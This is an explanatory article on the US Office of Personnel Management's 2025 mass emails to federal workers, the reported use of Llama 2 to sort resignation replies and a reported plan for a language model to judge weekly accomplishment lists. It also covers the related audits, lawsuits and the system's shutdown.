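# Language Models and the "What Did You Do Last Week?" Emails to US Federal Workers

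## The two emails and how agencies responded

In early 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, sent federal workers two mass emails inviting replies. The first, on 28 January, offered them a paid resignation. The second, on 22 February, had the subject line "What did you do last week?" and asked for about five accomplishments. Wired reported that Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, sorted replies to the first email. NBC News reported that a language model would use replies to the second to determine whether the government needed each job.

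The demand for accomplishments came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that President Donald Trump set up by executive order on 20 January 2025. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led DOGE in practice until he left the government in May 2025, although the White House named someone else as its administrator. DOGE shut down on 4 July 2026, the end date Trump had set when he created it. Mion (2026) reported in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings and fell far short of its original goals.

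OPM had no ready way to email every federal worker at once, so its new leaders, who also arrived on 20 January, had a system running within four days. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025), the system combined Microsoft's email and messaging services with one specialist's computer, which ran scripts that sent messages from hr@opm.gov and analysed the replies. The mailing list came from a file of names and addresses that OPM exported from its personnel database.

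### From the test emails to the last weekly list

OPM's *Federal Government-Wide Email Communication Test* (2025), a notice dated 23 January, announced that the agency was testing a way to reach all civilian employees from a single address. The inspector general's office dates the two test emails to 24 and 26 January. Some workers seem to have received one earlier. ABC News' *Trump administration testing system to message all federal workers* (2025) describes a message headed "Email Test" that surprised them on Thursday the 23rd.

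The resignation offer followed on 28 January under the title "Fork in the Road", which Musk had also used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff after he bought the company. Under the terms in OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025), workers who accepted would keep their pay and benefits until 30 September 2025, whatever their workload, and would not have to return to the office. They could accept by replying "Resign" from a government account. OPM told those who preferred to stay that most agencies would probably shrink and that it could not promise them their jobs. It also wrote that replying was voluntary and that there was "no penalty for nonresponse". About 75,000 people took the offer, according to the NBC News story *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, republished by NBC Bay Area.

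The second email was much shorter. On Saturday 22 February OPM asked workers for "approx. 5 bullets of what you accomplished last week and cc your manager". OPM told them to leave out classified information, links and attachments, and to answer by 11:59 p.m. on Monday.

Most workers, however, encountered the request along with a threat. OPB's *Elon Musk says federal employees must either document their work or lose* (2025) reports that Musk announced the email on X, the social network he owns, several hours before it arrived, and added, "Failure to respond will be taken as a resignation." The email did not contain this threat. Musk later called the exercise "a very basic pulse check". He argued that some workers did so little that they never read their email, and that others might not exist, with someone else collecting their pay. *Pentagon, FBI and other key federal agencies refuse to comply*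 (Peoples, Tucker and Seitz, 2025) notes that he offered no evidence of such fraud.

By the White House's count, less than half of federal workers answered the first email. A second, "What did you do last week? Part II", began to arrive late on Friday 28 February and required workers to send a list of accomplishments every Monday. Workers whose whole job was classified or sensitive could now reply with a single sentence saying so. Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025) reported in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments* that, according to a person with knowledge of the plan, individual agencies were supposed to send this round themselves. OPM cannot hire or fire other agencies' staff, so a request from a worker's own agency would have made it easier to punish workers who didn't reply. Staff at two agencies again got the email from OPM's address, while staff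 at a third got it from an address inside their own department.

The weekly lists officially continued until August, though many agencies had stopped asking for them well before then. The Defense Department formally dropped the requirement in May. Scott Kupor, a venture capitalist who became OPM's director in July, soon called processing the replies "very manual" and "not efficient", according to *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*, a Reuters report published by KSL. On 5 August OPM rescinded its guidance. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*, Kupor said OPM would no longer "manage the five things process nor utilize it internally", reasoning that managers already had other ways to know what their teams were doing. Three days later, in *Supporting Agencies Through Change*, Kupor (2025)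 added that managers who liked the practice could keep it, but OPM would not maintain a central inbox for it.

At least one agency has since returned to the idea. Robles (2026), in *GSA brings back daily work reports, with threat of disciplinary action*, reported in November 2026 that the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, now requires its technology staff to submit a report by 6 p.m. every day. They must list what they accomplished, what they will do next and any obstacles they face.

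### Whether anyone had to reply

Musk's post did not make clear how silence could amount to resignation. Many federal workers have civil service protection against dismissal without cause, and OPM, which sent the email, was not their employer. OPM had also published a privacy impact assessment on 5 February, an official account of what the email system collected and why, that described replies as voluntary. Michigan Public's *'What did you do last week?' email stokes confusion and anger* (2025) reports that workers began sharing that document within hours.

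Agencies gave their employees conflicting instructions over the weekend. Kash Patel, the new FBI director and a close ally of Trump, told staff to "pause any responses" because the bureau would conduct its own reviews. The Defense Department gave the same instruction for the same reason. At the State Department, acting undersecretary Tibor Nagy wrote that leadership would respond on employees' behalf and that no employee was "obligated to report their activities outside of their Department chain of command". The Transportation Department told its staff to send in their five points, and its secretary, Sean Duffy, posted his own answer on social media. Treasury, Commerce, Interior and Veterans Affairs also asked employees to reply.

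The agencies that refused were mainly defending their authority over their own staff, and several of these agencies handle secret information. Trump's own appointees ran them, so the refusals were not a revolt by career officials. Trump played down the disagreement, saying the FBI and the State Department had acted "in a friendly manner".

The Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff conflicting instructions. Its acting general counsel told some of them not to reply. On Sunday morning the department told everyone to reply, and that evening it told them to wait. Michigan Public's *Federal agencies still can't agree on 'What did you do last week?'* (2025) quotes a fourth message, sent late on Monday, which said that the department had no expectation that anyone would respond and that those who did should assume "malign foreign actors" would read what they wrote.

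That last change followed new advice from OPM. On Monday 24 February, the Justice Department told its employees what OPM had said at a meeting of the government's personnel chiefs: replies were voluntary, and failing to reply was not a resignation, contrary to what Musk had posted. This account of a closed meeting is second-hand but probably accurate, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a separate agency, told its own staff the same two things.

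OPM did not repeat them in public. Later that day its acting director, Charles Ezell, sent agency heads a memo, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025), which described an "expectation" and did not use the word "voluntary". Agency heads could exclude people from this expectation if they told OPM whom they had excluded and why. Replies were to go to agency leadership, with a copy to OPM. Agencies were to "review responses and evaluate non-responses", allowing for people who were on leave or had no access to email, and to consider "any appropriate actions" against those who failed to answer. Each agency's leaders would decide what action to take, if any. Ezell also exempted the Executive Office of the President, citing the law on presidential records. On its face that exemption covered DOGE, which was part of that office.

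Under both the earlier advice and the memo, workers who didn't reply would not automatically lose their jobs. But an agency that followed the memo could discipline a worker for ignoring a request that OPM had reportedly called optional hours earlier.

Late that night Musk complained on X that the test had been "utterly trivial", since a worker only had to "type some words and press send", and that many had failed it, some at their managers' urging. He wrote that they would get another chance, subject to the president's discretion, and that "Failure to respond a second time will result in termination." One worker told NPR, the public radio network, "I hate to comply, but I feel it's safer to respond."

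Trump had defended the email earlier the same day, telling reporters there was "a lot of genius" in it because people who did not answer might not be working or might not exist. He said anyone who did not answer was "sort of semi-fired" or fired. Like Musk, he gave no evidence that the payroll included imaginary workers.

Some of the criticism came from Republicans. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska called the message an "absurd weekend email" and, in remarks that NBC News reported, "intimidation". In The Hill's *Murkowski knocks Musk over 'absurd weekend email'*, she argues that if Musk wanted to understand what federal workers accomplished, he should "get to know each department and agency" and learn about the jobs he was trying to cut. By that reasoning, a list of five points would not give him that understanding, whether a person or a language model read it. Unions added the email to a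 lawsuit they had already brought against OPM.

The Defense Department, one of the most prominent holdouts, changed course within ten days. In emails released as the Department of Defense's *DoD Guidance* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all civilian employees on 3 March to submit five bullet points within 48 hours. Their supervisors would include these in weekly reports. Among the released replies, a personnel security specialist with the presidential helicopter squadron wrote five terse lines about clearance trackers and interviews, while an instructor in military acquisition wrote five long ones that mentioned eliminating waste and "precious tax dollars". Another recipient replied that they did not work for the department and asked it to stop emailing them.

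### Sorting, summarising and judging a reply

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A user gives it some text and an instruction, and it writes an answer piece by piece. The best-known models are called large language models because both the program and the text it learned from are large. Because the instruction is in ordinary language, the same model can perform quite different tasks on the same email, some of them much easier to get right than others.

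Take an invented reply from a technician who looks after a dam for the Interior Department:

- Inspected two spillway gates and filed both reports
- Answered a contractor's questions about replacement seals
- Updated the inspection schedule for March
- Completed annual ethics training
- Covered Thursday's control-room shift for a colleague on leave

Sorting means putting the reply into one of several fixed categories, such as "list of accomplishments", "all work is sensitive", "complaint" and "automatic out-of-office message". For this reply, the model should answer "list of accomplishments", and anyone who reads the email can see that this is right. The model's error rate is also simple to measure, because people can label a few hundred replies by hand and count how often the model disagrees with them.

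A model summarising the reply might write, "Inspected spillway gates, dealt with a contractor and the inspection schedule, and covered a control-room shift." A reader can still check this against the original and would catch an invented task. Omissions are harder to grade because every summary leaves something out and there is no single correct choice. This summary leaves out the ethics training, which seems harmless. If it had left out the control-room shift, a manager who saw only the summary would not know that the technician can run the control room.

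Judging means deciding what the reply shows about the worker or the job. According to NBC's sources, the model would determine whether someone's work was "mission-critical". It could say the dam technician's work qualifies because spillway gates protect people downstream, or give an equally fluent argument that it doesn't because three of the five items are paperwork, correspondence or training. The email leaves out how many other people can inspect those gates, whether the law requires the inspections, and what would happen if a gate stuck during a flood. A model with only the email must fill these gaps with general patterns from its training, or be swayed by the technician's wording. To check its answer, somebody would have to ask the people who run the dam.

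Judging a job is also different from judging the person who does it. A diligent worker can fill a list with tasks that nobody needs, and a guard in an essential post may have nothing to report because the week was quiet.

Judging can easily be mistaken for sorting, because "mission-critical" and "not mission-critical" are also two categories and the model's output is just as short. The practical test is whether a careful human could get the answer from the reply alone. They could tell whether the reply is a list of accomplishments, but usually not whether the government needs the job.

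Musk's "pulse check" did not require a language model. If the only aim was to see whether a worker could type some words and press send, counting who had replied would have been enough.

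## Sorting replies to the resignation offer with Llama 2

Workers could reply to the resignation offer to accept it, refuse it, ask about a pension or insult the sender, so OPM could not have learned who was leaving just by counting replies. According to Wired, people from DOGE used Llama 2 to help work this out.

### The offer and how many people took it

The email from OPM included a full resignation letter, and the one-word reply "Resign" counted as agreeing to it. Workers who agreed also let OPM review their acceptance and pass it to their agency.

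The offer excluded military personnel, postal workers and staff in immigration enforcement and national security, and agencies could exempt other jobs. OPM's later blog post *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real* says OPM left that choice to agencies because it does not "pretend to know enough about the day-to-day needs of any agency".

Workers originally had until 6 February to accept, but a federal judge paused the deadline. LLRX's *Deferred Resignation Email to Federal Employees Issued January 28, 2025* (2025) reproduces part of a New York Times story in which an OPM spokesperson said more than 65,000 workers had accepted by midday on 7 February. In *Declaration of Greg Hogan* (2025), a sworn statement, OPM's chief information officer gave 12 February as the date the program closed. The early total was about 75,000 acceptances.

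That total has since almost doubled, largely because agencies ran further rounds of their own. OPM's *Workforce Changes* page gives 141,084 departures under the program in data up to September 2026. The number may still rise, since OPM has yet to process some departures and lacks part of the Defense Department's data for that month. An earlier OPM estimate was higher, about 154,000, according to Partnership for Public Service's *More Than 150,000 Federal Workers Accepted Trump's Resignation Incentives*. That estimate covered everyone the government was paying not to work under its new resignation incentives, while the newer figure comes from personnel records, which may explain part of the gap. Llama 2 could have helped count only the first 75,000 or so, who answered the January email.

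### What Wired reported

In May 2025 Wired reported, based on internal materials it had viewed, that DOGE affiliates at OPM "tested and used" Llama 2 to classify replies to the offer and count how many people accepted. Meta and OPM did not comment. Wired wrote that the model appeared to have run on local machines, while Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, a summary by a Ukrainian technology site, states this as fact.

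The DOGE affiliates were people who worked on DOGE's projects while holding posts at OPM. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the American Federation of Government Employees in a privacy lawsuit against OPM, lists 16 of them. One was Riccardo Biasini, a former Tesla engineer who became a senior adviser at OPM on 20 January and, by the unions' account, was also on loan to DOGE from 27 January. Mezha credits Biasini with building the technical side of the mass emails, though none of this shows who ran Llama 2.

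OPM's own documents are consistent with Wired's account but do not confirm it. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), issued 16 days after the offer closed, states that employees "programmatically evaluate responses" and analyse their substance, using government computers and Microsoft applications. The audit by the OPM Office of the Inspector General describes one specialist's scripts for analysing replies. Neither document mentions a language model, and a script can analyse email without one.

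Wired did not establish what instructions the model received, how often it was wrong, whether people checked its output, or whether any worker's status depended on it. The phrase "tested and used" could mean anything from a trial on a small batch to a pass over every reply. ProPublica obtained the code and model instructions for another DOGE tool, which reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and outside experts could then point to specific flaws. Nobody has published the code or instructions used on the resignation replies. A similar check may no longer be possible, because when OPM shut the email system down in August 2025, Hogan wrote that he would authorise officials to dispose of all copies of its records.

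### Running the model on a local machine

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Like other language models, it consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The smallest version has about 7 billion weights and the largest 70 billion. Meta let people download the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could run the model without an internet connection. At two bytes per weight, the smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes, and compressed copies fit on a good laptop.

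Most people use language models through a company's website or app, which sends whatever they type to the company's servers. If OPM's staff ran Llama 2 locally instead, neither Meta nor any other AI company received the replies, which included the names of people who planned to leave and anything else they had written.

Running Llama 2 locally does not secure copies of the replies stored elsewhere or restrict people who already have access to them. According to The Record, OPM's first privacy assessment limited access to a "handful" of its staff. The inspector general's office later found that replies to OPM's mass emails may have been stored in Microsoft mailboxes, on the specialist's laptop and in archives, and that staff had shared them with multiple officials through Microsoft's online storage.

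OPM did not need Meta's consent to use Llama 2. Meta's licence let most organisations use the model free of charge, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without Meta knowing. Meta has little control even over uses it objects to. ITC.ua, another Ukrainian technology site, notes that the Chinese military had based its own model on Llama 2, a use Meta called unauthorised.

Many people had assumed that Musk's team would use Grok, the model made by his company xAI. According to Wired, the team apparently did not because Grok was a closed model at the time, so outsiders could use it only through xAI. xAI had in fact released the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, but that version was more than four times the size of the largest Llama 2 and xAI had not trained it to follow instructions, so it would have been a poor choice for an office computer.

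Llama 2 was already old by early 2025, and Meta had released several successors. Fortune (2025) reported that the General Services Administration had given about 1,500 of its workers a chatbot, GSAi, which could run on the newer Llama 3.2. An old model is probably good enough to recognise the word "Resign", but it is more likely to misread sarcasm or a long, conditional answer.

### From a reply to a count

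In this kind of sorting, a script usually goes through the mailbox one reply at a time and puts an instruction before each reply, such as "Does the writer accept the resignation offer? Answer with one word: accept, decline or other." The model writes a label, which the script stores next to the sender's address. After the last reply, the script counts the addresses marked "accept".

A keyword search is simpler, but it would misclassify some replies. A script that looked for "resign" would match "I do not resign" and "Elon Musk should resign". It might also match an automatic out-of-office message, because email programs often copy the original message below a reply, and OPM's original contained the word many times.

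A stricter rule that accepts only the single word "Resign" would avoid these mistakes, but it would miss people whose email program adds a signature and anyone who wrote "resign and retire", which OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions* told workers they were welcome to do. A language model can handle all of these cases, at least in principle. It is probably sensible to use a simple rule to accept the plain one-word replies, have a model sort the rest, and have a person read whatever remains unclear.

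All of these methods also have to process the replies that are not acceptances. OPM had promised workers that it would not review, forward or keep such replies, except as records laws required. If the model classified every reply, as Wired's account suggests, OPM could have kept that promise only if "review" meant review by a person.

As an invented example, suppose 200,000 people reply, 75,000 of them accept, and the model mislabels 1% of each group.

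| | Model records "accept" | Model records "not accept" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker accepted | 74,250 | 750 | 75,000 |
| Worker did not accept | 1,250 | 123,750 | 125,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 124,500 | 200,000 |

The model misses 750 acceptances and wrongly records 1,250 people as resigning. These errors partly cancel out, so its count of 75,500 is only 0.7% too high, which would be accurate enough for a press statement. The model's output would be much less reliable as a list of who is leaving, since about one in every 60 people on it would not have resigned.

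Asking the workers is an easy way to correct these errors. Each of the 1,250 knows that they did not resign and can say so without any expertise or access to the model. Their sent mail also has a copy of their reply.

OPM had a partial check of this kind. It promised a confirmation email to everyone who accepted, though its FAQ page warned that the email could take up to 72 hours. A worker whom the model had wrongly recorded as resigning would get an unexpected confirmation and could object. A worker whose acceptance the model had missed would get no email and could ask why, but someone who replied on the last day might not notice until the program had closed.

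An acknowledgement like this works only if the worker reads it. Someone on sick leave might not see it for weeks, and by then their agency could have begun to reassign their work. OPM told workers that this kind of reorganisation would probably be a valid reason to refuse to let them withdraw a resignation. A worker who had never resigned would still have to argue their case, though it would be much stronger than that of someone who had changed their mind. According to the privacy assessment, workers should raise mistakes in the data with a manager or personnel officer at their own agency.

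Requiring a signature is safer, because nothing happens if the worker doesn't respond. Ezell and Kloster (2025) sent agencies a template agreement in *Legality of Deferred Resignation Program* for the worker and the agency to sign. It sets out the leave and the final date, and gives workers aged 40 or over 45 days to consider it and another seven to change their minds. If an agency required this agreement, mislabeling a reply could hardly have led to a worker losing their job, because the worker would also have had to sign the agreement. But OPM described the template as something agencies could use, and the original email promised further paperwork only "if any", so the protection depended on the agency.

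### Lawmakers' concerns about data and AI

Five weeks before Wired's report, more than 40 House Democrats wrote to the White House budget director, Russell Vought, about DOGE's use of AI on government data. In their letter (Office of Rep. Beyer, 2025), they cited news reports that DOGE had fed sensitive Education Department data into an AI system and that one of its staff had built an assistant on Grok-2 and hosted it on a personal website. Most of their concerns apply to any model that reads employees' email, though they did not mention Llama 2 or the resignation replies.

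Their main security worry was that the company operating an AI system would receive any data fed into it and might use that data to train new models. They also feared that Musk would profit if xAI gained access to government data that its competitors could not get. Running Llama 2 locally would address both concerns fairly well, because neither Meta nor xAI would have received the data. OPM's staff could in theory have trained a model on the replies, but Wired did not report that they did.

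The lawmakers also asked Vought to end the use of any AI system that had not been formally approved. Running a model locally does not show that it was approved. The inspector general found that OPM launched the email system without the usual assessment by its two technical review boards and, as of August 2025, had not properly tested security controls specific to the system. OPM replied that its chief information officer had approved the system directly and that the boards could only have advised him. Neither the audit nor OPM's reply shows whether anyone separately approved a language model.

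The unions' lawsuit raises another problem that running a model locally cannot solve, which is improper access by people inside OPM. The American Federation of Government Employees argues that OPM broke privacy law by giving DOGE's staff access to personnel records they did not need, and in June 2025 a federal judge found that it probably had. Hogan had told the court that the key engineers were all OPM employees. The case concerns OPM's personnel databases rather than the resignation replies, but the replies could be exposed in the same way.

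Finally, the lawmakers objected that language models make frequent errors and show bias, and asked the government not to use them to decide whom to dismiss. Where a model runs does not affect its accuracy. Errors and bias were less of a concern with the resignation offer, because the workers had made the decision themselves and the model only had to recognise it. Wired could not confirm that anyone also used Llama 2 on the weekly lists, but noted that the code could have been reused.

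## What happened to the weekly lists

Wired had internal materials for its report on the resignation replies, but those materials did not show anyone using Llama 2 on the weekly lists. The public evidence about AI and the lists is weaker, coming from anonymous sources, politicians' remarks, OPM's paperwork and an audit that OPM officials obstructed.

### A reported plan and a denial

On Monday 24 February 2025, hours before the first lists were due, NBC News reported that the replies would go into a large language model to determine whether each person's work was mission-critical, citing three people with knowledge of the system. The version republished by NBC Bay Area does not name the model or explain what would happen to someone whose job was deemed unnecessary. OPM did not immediately answer when NBC asked whether people would also review the replies, and the White House declined to comment.

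Three sources are fairly good evidence that somebody had such a plan, but they could not show that anyone carried it out, because workers were still sending in their replies.

The sources also told NBC that OPM had barred links and attachments because it planned to use AI. This is plausible, since plain text is easiest to give a model, but the ban is weak evidence of such a plan. Plain text is also easiest for an ordinary script to process, and attachments can carry malicious software. OPM later told its inspector general that the same instruction was a way of protecting data.

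Musk responded on X the same day. Baio reports in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* that Musk wrote "No LLM needed here" and called the email a check on whether a worker "had a pulse" and could reply. Musk was in a position to know, but he had an obvious reason to play the story down while workers were deciding whether to reply. He also wrote only that a model wasn't needed, which doesn't rule out using one. His denial would also be compatible with a plan that DOGE had considered and dropped.

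NBC said a remark that day by Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, "seemed to confirm" the reports. Johnson told an audience in Washington that Musk had created "algorithms that are constantly crawling through the data" inside the agencies, and that Musk had told him "the data doesn't lie". The remark is very weak evidence about the weekly lists, because Johnson did not mention them, was describing something already under way when the first lists were still arriving, and seems to have been repeating what Musk had told him. He may well have meant DOGE's work on spending records, since The Washington Post had reported that month that DOGE was using AI to analyse spending at the Education Department.

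### Two versions of the privacy assessment

OPM gives its account of what it did with replies in the privacy impact assessment for its email system. The agency published the first version on 5 February, nine days after plaintiffs filed a lawsuit alleging that no assessment existed.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does v. Office of Personnel Management* reports that two people with government email addresses sued under pseudonyms on 27 January and that five more joined later. They relied on the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of certain systems before using them. OPM replied that the requirement protects members of the public and does not cover systems that hold only federal employees' information. It said it had written its privacy assessment by choice.

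The plaintiffs asked for an emergency order to stop OPM using the system. Judge Randolph Moss refused on 6 February because OPM had published the assessment the day before. The plaintiffs tried again, arguing that the assessment was inadequate and partly false. On 17 February he refused again, finding that they lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete harm needed to sue. He considered a future data breach too speculative and did not regard work email addresses as highly sensitive. Reason's *In DOGE Lawsuit, Judge Declines To Block White House Emailing Federal Employees* also reports that he was not persuaded the plaintiffs had suffered a serious enough injury.

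The first weekly email went out five days later and gave the plaintiffs a new argument. FedScoop's *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system* quotes the 5 February version of the assessment, in which OPM called replies "explicitly voluntary" and told workers they could opt out "simply by not responding". Musk and several agency leaders had since told workers they had to reply. On 28 February the plaintiffs asked Moss to penalise the government for giving the court a false document.

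That same day OPM replaced the assessment without announcing it. Under the new version, workers could still decline to reply, but the consequences would "vary depending on the particular email at issue". The second request for accomplishments began to arrive that night. The government's lawyers told the court that they had "never vouched for the substantive 'accuracy'" of the assessment.

The first version may have been accurate when OPM wrote it. OPM had by then sent only test messages and the resignation offer, and had told workers they did not have to answer the offer. By 28 February, Ezell had told agencies to consider action against people who ignored the weekly email, so the old wording no longer matched OPM's policy.

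In the new version, OPM also wrote that its employees "programmatically evaluate responses" and analyse their substance. OPM was answering a standard question about whether a project uses technology to look for "a predictive pattern or an anomaly". It expected to refine these analyses over time and added that replies might help "in making personnel decisions". OPM's contact for the document was Biasini, one of the DOGE affiliates on the unions' list, and Hogan approved it.

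This is stronger evidence than any statement made on 24 February, because OPM was describing its own system in an official document. It is hard to reconcile with Musk's account, since checking that an employee is alive doesn't require analysing the substance of the reply. But "programmatically" could describe anything from a script that counts blank emails to a language model that reads every word. The assessment also covers all of OPM's mass emails, including the resignation offer, for which a "personnel decision" might have meant only processing the resignation of someone who had asked to leave. The passage shows that OPM left itself free to use the weekly lists in decisions about people's jobs, but not that it ever did.

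In April 2025 the plaintiffs in the lawsuit asked to represent everyone in the executive branch whose details were in the system, probably more than 2.4 million people. Moss dismissed the suit on 22 December, again for lack of standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Over OPM's Use of Mass Email System Dismissed* (2025). One reason, according to MLex's *US OPM wins dismissal of employees' claims over unsecured data collection* (2025), was that the named plaintiffs had not claimed to have sent anything sensitive in reply to OPM's emails. A ruling on standing did not require him to decide whether either assessment was accurate or what OPM's programs did with the replies, so the lawsuit left both questions unsettled.

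### Kupor's account

Scott Kupor seems to have been the first OPM official to talk publicly about using AI on the weekly lists. In a late July 2025 interview for FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*, a reporter asked him whether OPM had used it. "I would say very light," he answered. He said there was "probably some summarization activity or something" and that he was "not sure that there was any deep analysis".

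Kupor had taken office on 14 July, almost five months after the first lists came in, so he was presumably relying on what colleagues had told him. His wording suggests that he had not looked into it closely. He was also vague about security, saying that he did not know the exact protocols for the replies but that OPM protected them like any other data.

The head of OPM had little reason to protect Musk. A week earlier, he had told reporters that he had spoken to Musk only once, by phone, and had questioned whether the lists were worth collecting, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's New HR Czar Immediately Turns Fire on Musk*. But he would not want workers to think that his agency had let a model judge their jobs.

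Kupor's answer is still the best evidence that somebody at OPM used AI on at least some of the lists. FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers* treats it as partly confirming the earlier reports. It does not support the more alarming claim from NBC's sources, that a model would judge whether jobs were necessary, because Kupor described a model that shortened text. He did not name the model, estimate how many lists it had summarised or identify who read the summaries. An official could have used a summary to judge a worker, but Kupor did not suggest that anyone had.

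Kupor's other descriptions also make large-scale AI analysis seem less likely. He had already called the process "very manual", which would be an odd way to describe a model reading every list, though he may have meant the work of passing replies on. He said OPM collected the lists and forwarded them to any agency that wanted them, for the agency to do "whatever it is that they ultimately decided to do". He thought there had been little activity in the previous month or two, although an OPM spokeswoman confirmed that replies were still arriving.

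His account therefore doesn't cover what agencies did with their own copies. An agency could have put its workers' lists into a chatbot without OPM knowing, and some agencies already had chatbots.

### The inspector general's audit

The only outside investigators known to have questioned the specialist who ran the email system came from the OPM Office of the Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the agency. They had particular reason to worry about the system's security because in 2015, after their office had warned for years about weak controls, OPM disclosed a breach that exposed personal information about roughly 22 million people.

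The inspector general's staff began with a risk assessment on 3 March 2025, after numerous hotline complaints and an inquiry from Congress. OPM's managers questioned the assessment and eventually asked for a full audit instead. These exchanges delayed a demonstration of the system by 41 days. At the demonstration on 22 April, an OPM official repeatedly interrupted and prevented the specialist from answering questions. The auditors arranged a second demonstration, which a different official interrupted. OPM also missed the deadline for all eight of the auditors' written requests for information and answered six of them incompletely.

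On 24 September the office published a "flash report", a warning it issues before finishing an audit. It concluded that OPM's leaders had overridden the agency's security and privacy controls to email the workforce quickly. OPM rejected five of the six recommendations and accepted the sixth, about cooperating with audits, only "in principle".

| Auditors' finding | OPM's reply | Auditors' response |
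|---|---|---|
| OPM skipped its usual review of changes to its network. | The chief information officer approved the system directly. Emailing all staff is routine at most organisations, and the need was urgent. | OPM has no fast procedure for approving urgent new systems and should create one. |
| OPM wrongly treated the email system as part of its personnel database, so the system never got its own security authorisation. | The system grew out of the database, and agencies have wide discretion over where one system ends and another begins. | The specialist said the system stood alone. Its mailing list came from a file that someone had exported and emailed. |
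| OPM had no procedure for handling sensitive or classified information in replies. | OPM had told workers not to send any. | The first weekly email ruled out classified information but did not mention other sensitive material. |
| OPM delayed the audit and obstructed access to staff and documents. | New staff and the switch from a risk assessment to an audit caused some delays. OPM had since centralised how it handles audits. | OPM gave no evidence that this had fixed the problem. |

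OPM has a reasonable point about the first of these. Most large employers can email all their staff, and a months-long review would be a poor way to approve something so ordinary. But OPM was also collecting and analysing the replies, which is riskier than sending a message. Shortly after the system launched, OPM's own technical staff recommended testing its controls "as soon as possible", but OPM had not properly done so by August.

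The third finding matters most for the weekly lists. Workers who thought their jobs depended on their answers had a reason to include impressive details, and they had one business day to decide what was safe to send in reply to the first email. From the second email onwards, OPM also told them to leave out sensitive information but did not define the term. The auditors suggested that some workers might have sent secrets to justify their jobs, but did not report finding any. OPM could not tell whether it had received classified material, and the auditors could not determine what security clearances the people with access had.

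Lists that are harmless individually can also be revealing when combined. A single list might mention a trip, and a month of lists from the same office might show what it was preparing for. Officials at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations arm, had raised this concern with The Washington Post in March.

The audit leaves the use of AI almost entirely unresolved. The auditors did not report what the specialist's scripts looked for in the replies, and they never mentioned a language model. That omission is not good evidence against large-scale use, because they were investigating security rather than AI, and officials had stopped the specialist from answering some of their questions. A script on a workstation can also pass text to a model, which is roughly how Llama 2 would have sorted the resignation replies.

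### The shutdown memo and the search for records

The system no longer existed when the flash report came out. The auditors sent OPM a draft on 4 August and met Kupor the same day. OPM announced the end of the weekly lists on 5 August, and on 8 August Hogan sent Kupor a memo shutting down the email system immediately. The auditors wrote that OPM had announced its plan to shut down the system in response to their concerns. OPM maintained that Kupor had decided to end the lists before he received the draft. He had told reporters in July that he was considering it, so both accounts may be partly true.

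In the memo, Hogan wrote that the weekly lists had served their three purposes, which were to set an expectation of accountability that inspired people to work harder, make workers reconsider whether their tasks were valuable, and help create a culture based on performance. He wrote this after consulting the officials in charge of the programme, but he gave no evidence that anyone had worked harder.

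All three are effects of asking for the lists, and could have occurred without anyone at OPM reading a reply or a model judging one. Hogan did not mention finding unnecessary jobs, which NBC's sources had predicted, or detecting imaginary employees, which Musk and Trump had suggested. This fits Kupor's account of light AI use fairly well. But Hogan wrote the memo after the event and also argued in it that the replies were no longer worth keeping, so it is a poor guide to what DOGE had intended in February.

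Hogan justified disposing of the replies by arguing that officials had already used some of them to create other records, such as personnel files, and that others had only short-term value. Agencies generally keep such short-term records for less than 180 days. In the February privacy assessment, OPM had placed the system's emails under a different set of rules, but in his memo, Hogan applied those rules only to certain senior officials. He did require staff to follow National Archives guidance when disposing of the records. The auditors noted that OPM's written procedure for closing systems was years out of date and planned to check how the closure went.

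It is unclear how much OPM has deleted. Many of the lists probably survive elsewhere, because workers copied their managers and OPM forwarded replies to some agencies. Those copies could show what people wrote, as the emails released by the Defense Department already do. But to learn how OPM analysed the replies, investigators would need the scripts, any instructions given to a model, and its output, which may have existed only at OPM.

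On 3 March 2025, the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward sent a set of requests, *Freedom of Information Action Request* (2025), for the output of any generative AI that nine federal bodies, including OPM and DOGE, had used in personnel matters. The group also requested the source code, the instructions and any studies testing whether the tools worked. A separate request covered messages from 22 named officials, including Hogan and Biasini, that contained terms such as "large language model" and "Grok".

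Two weeks later, Rep. Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, sent Ezell a letter asking whether OPM was using AI to review the replies and, if so, which program (Office of Rep. Watson Coleman, 2025). She gave him until 11:59 p.m. on a Monday, the same deadline workers had for the first list. It is unclear whether OPM answered her, or whether Democracy Forward's requests produced any records about the lists.

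The inspector general's office may be better able to find out, since it has questioned the specialist and promised a final report. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows no final report among those the office issued between October 2025 and March 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. At the end of March, one of the flash report's six recommendations was still open.

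## Objections to letting a model judge federal jobs, and the replies

NBC's sources described a plan in which a language model would decide, from a weekly list of about five bullet points, whether a federal worker's work was mission-critical. The objections are to that plan, since nobody has shown that a worker lost a job because of a model's assessment of their list.

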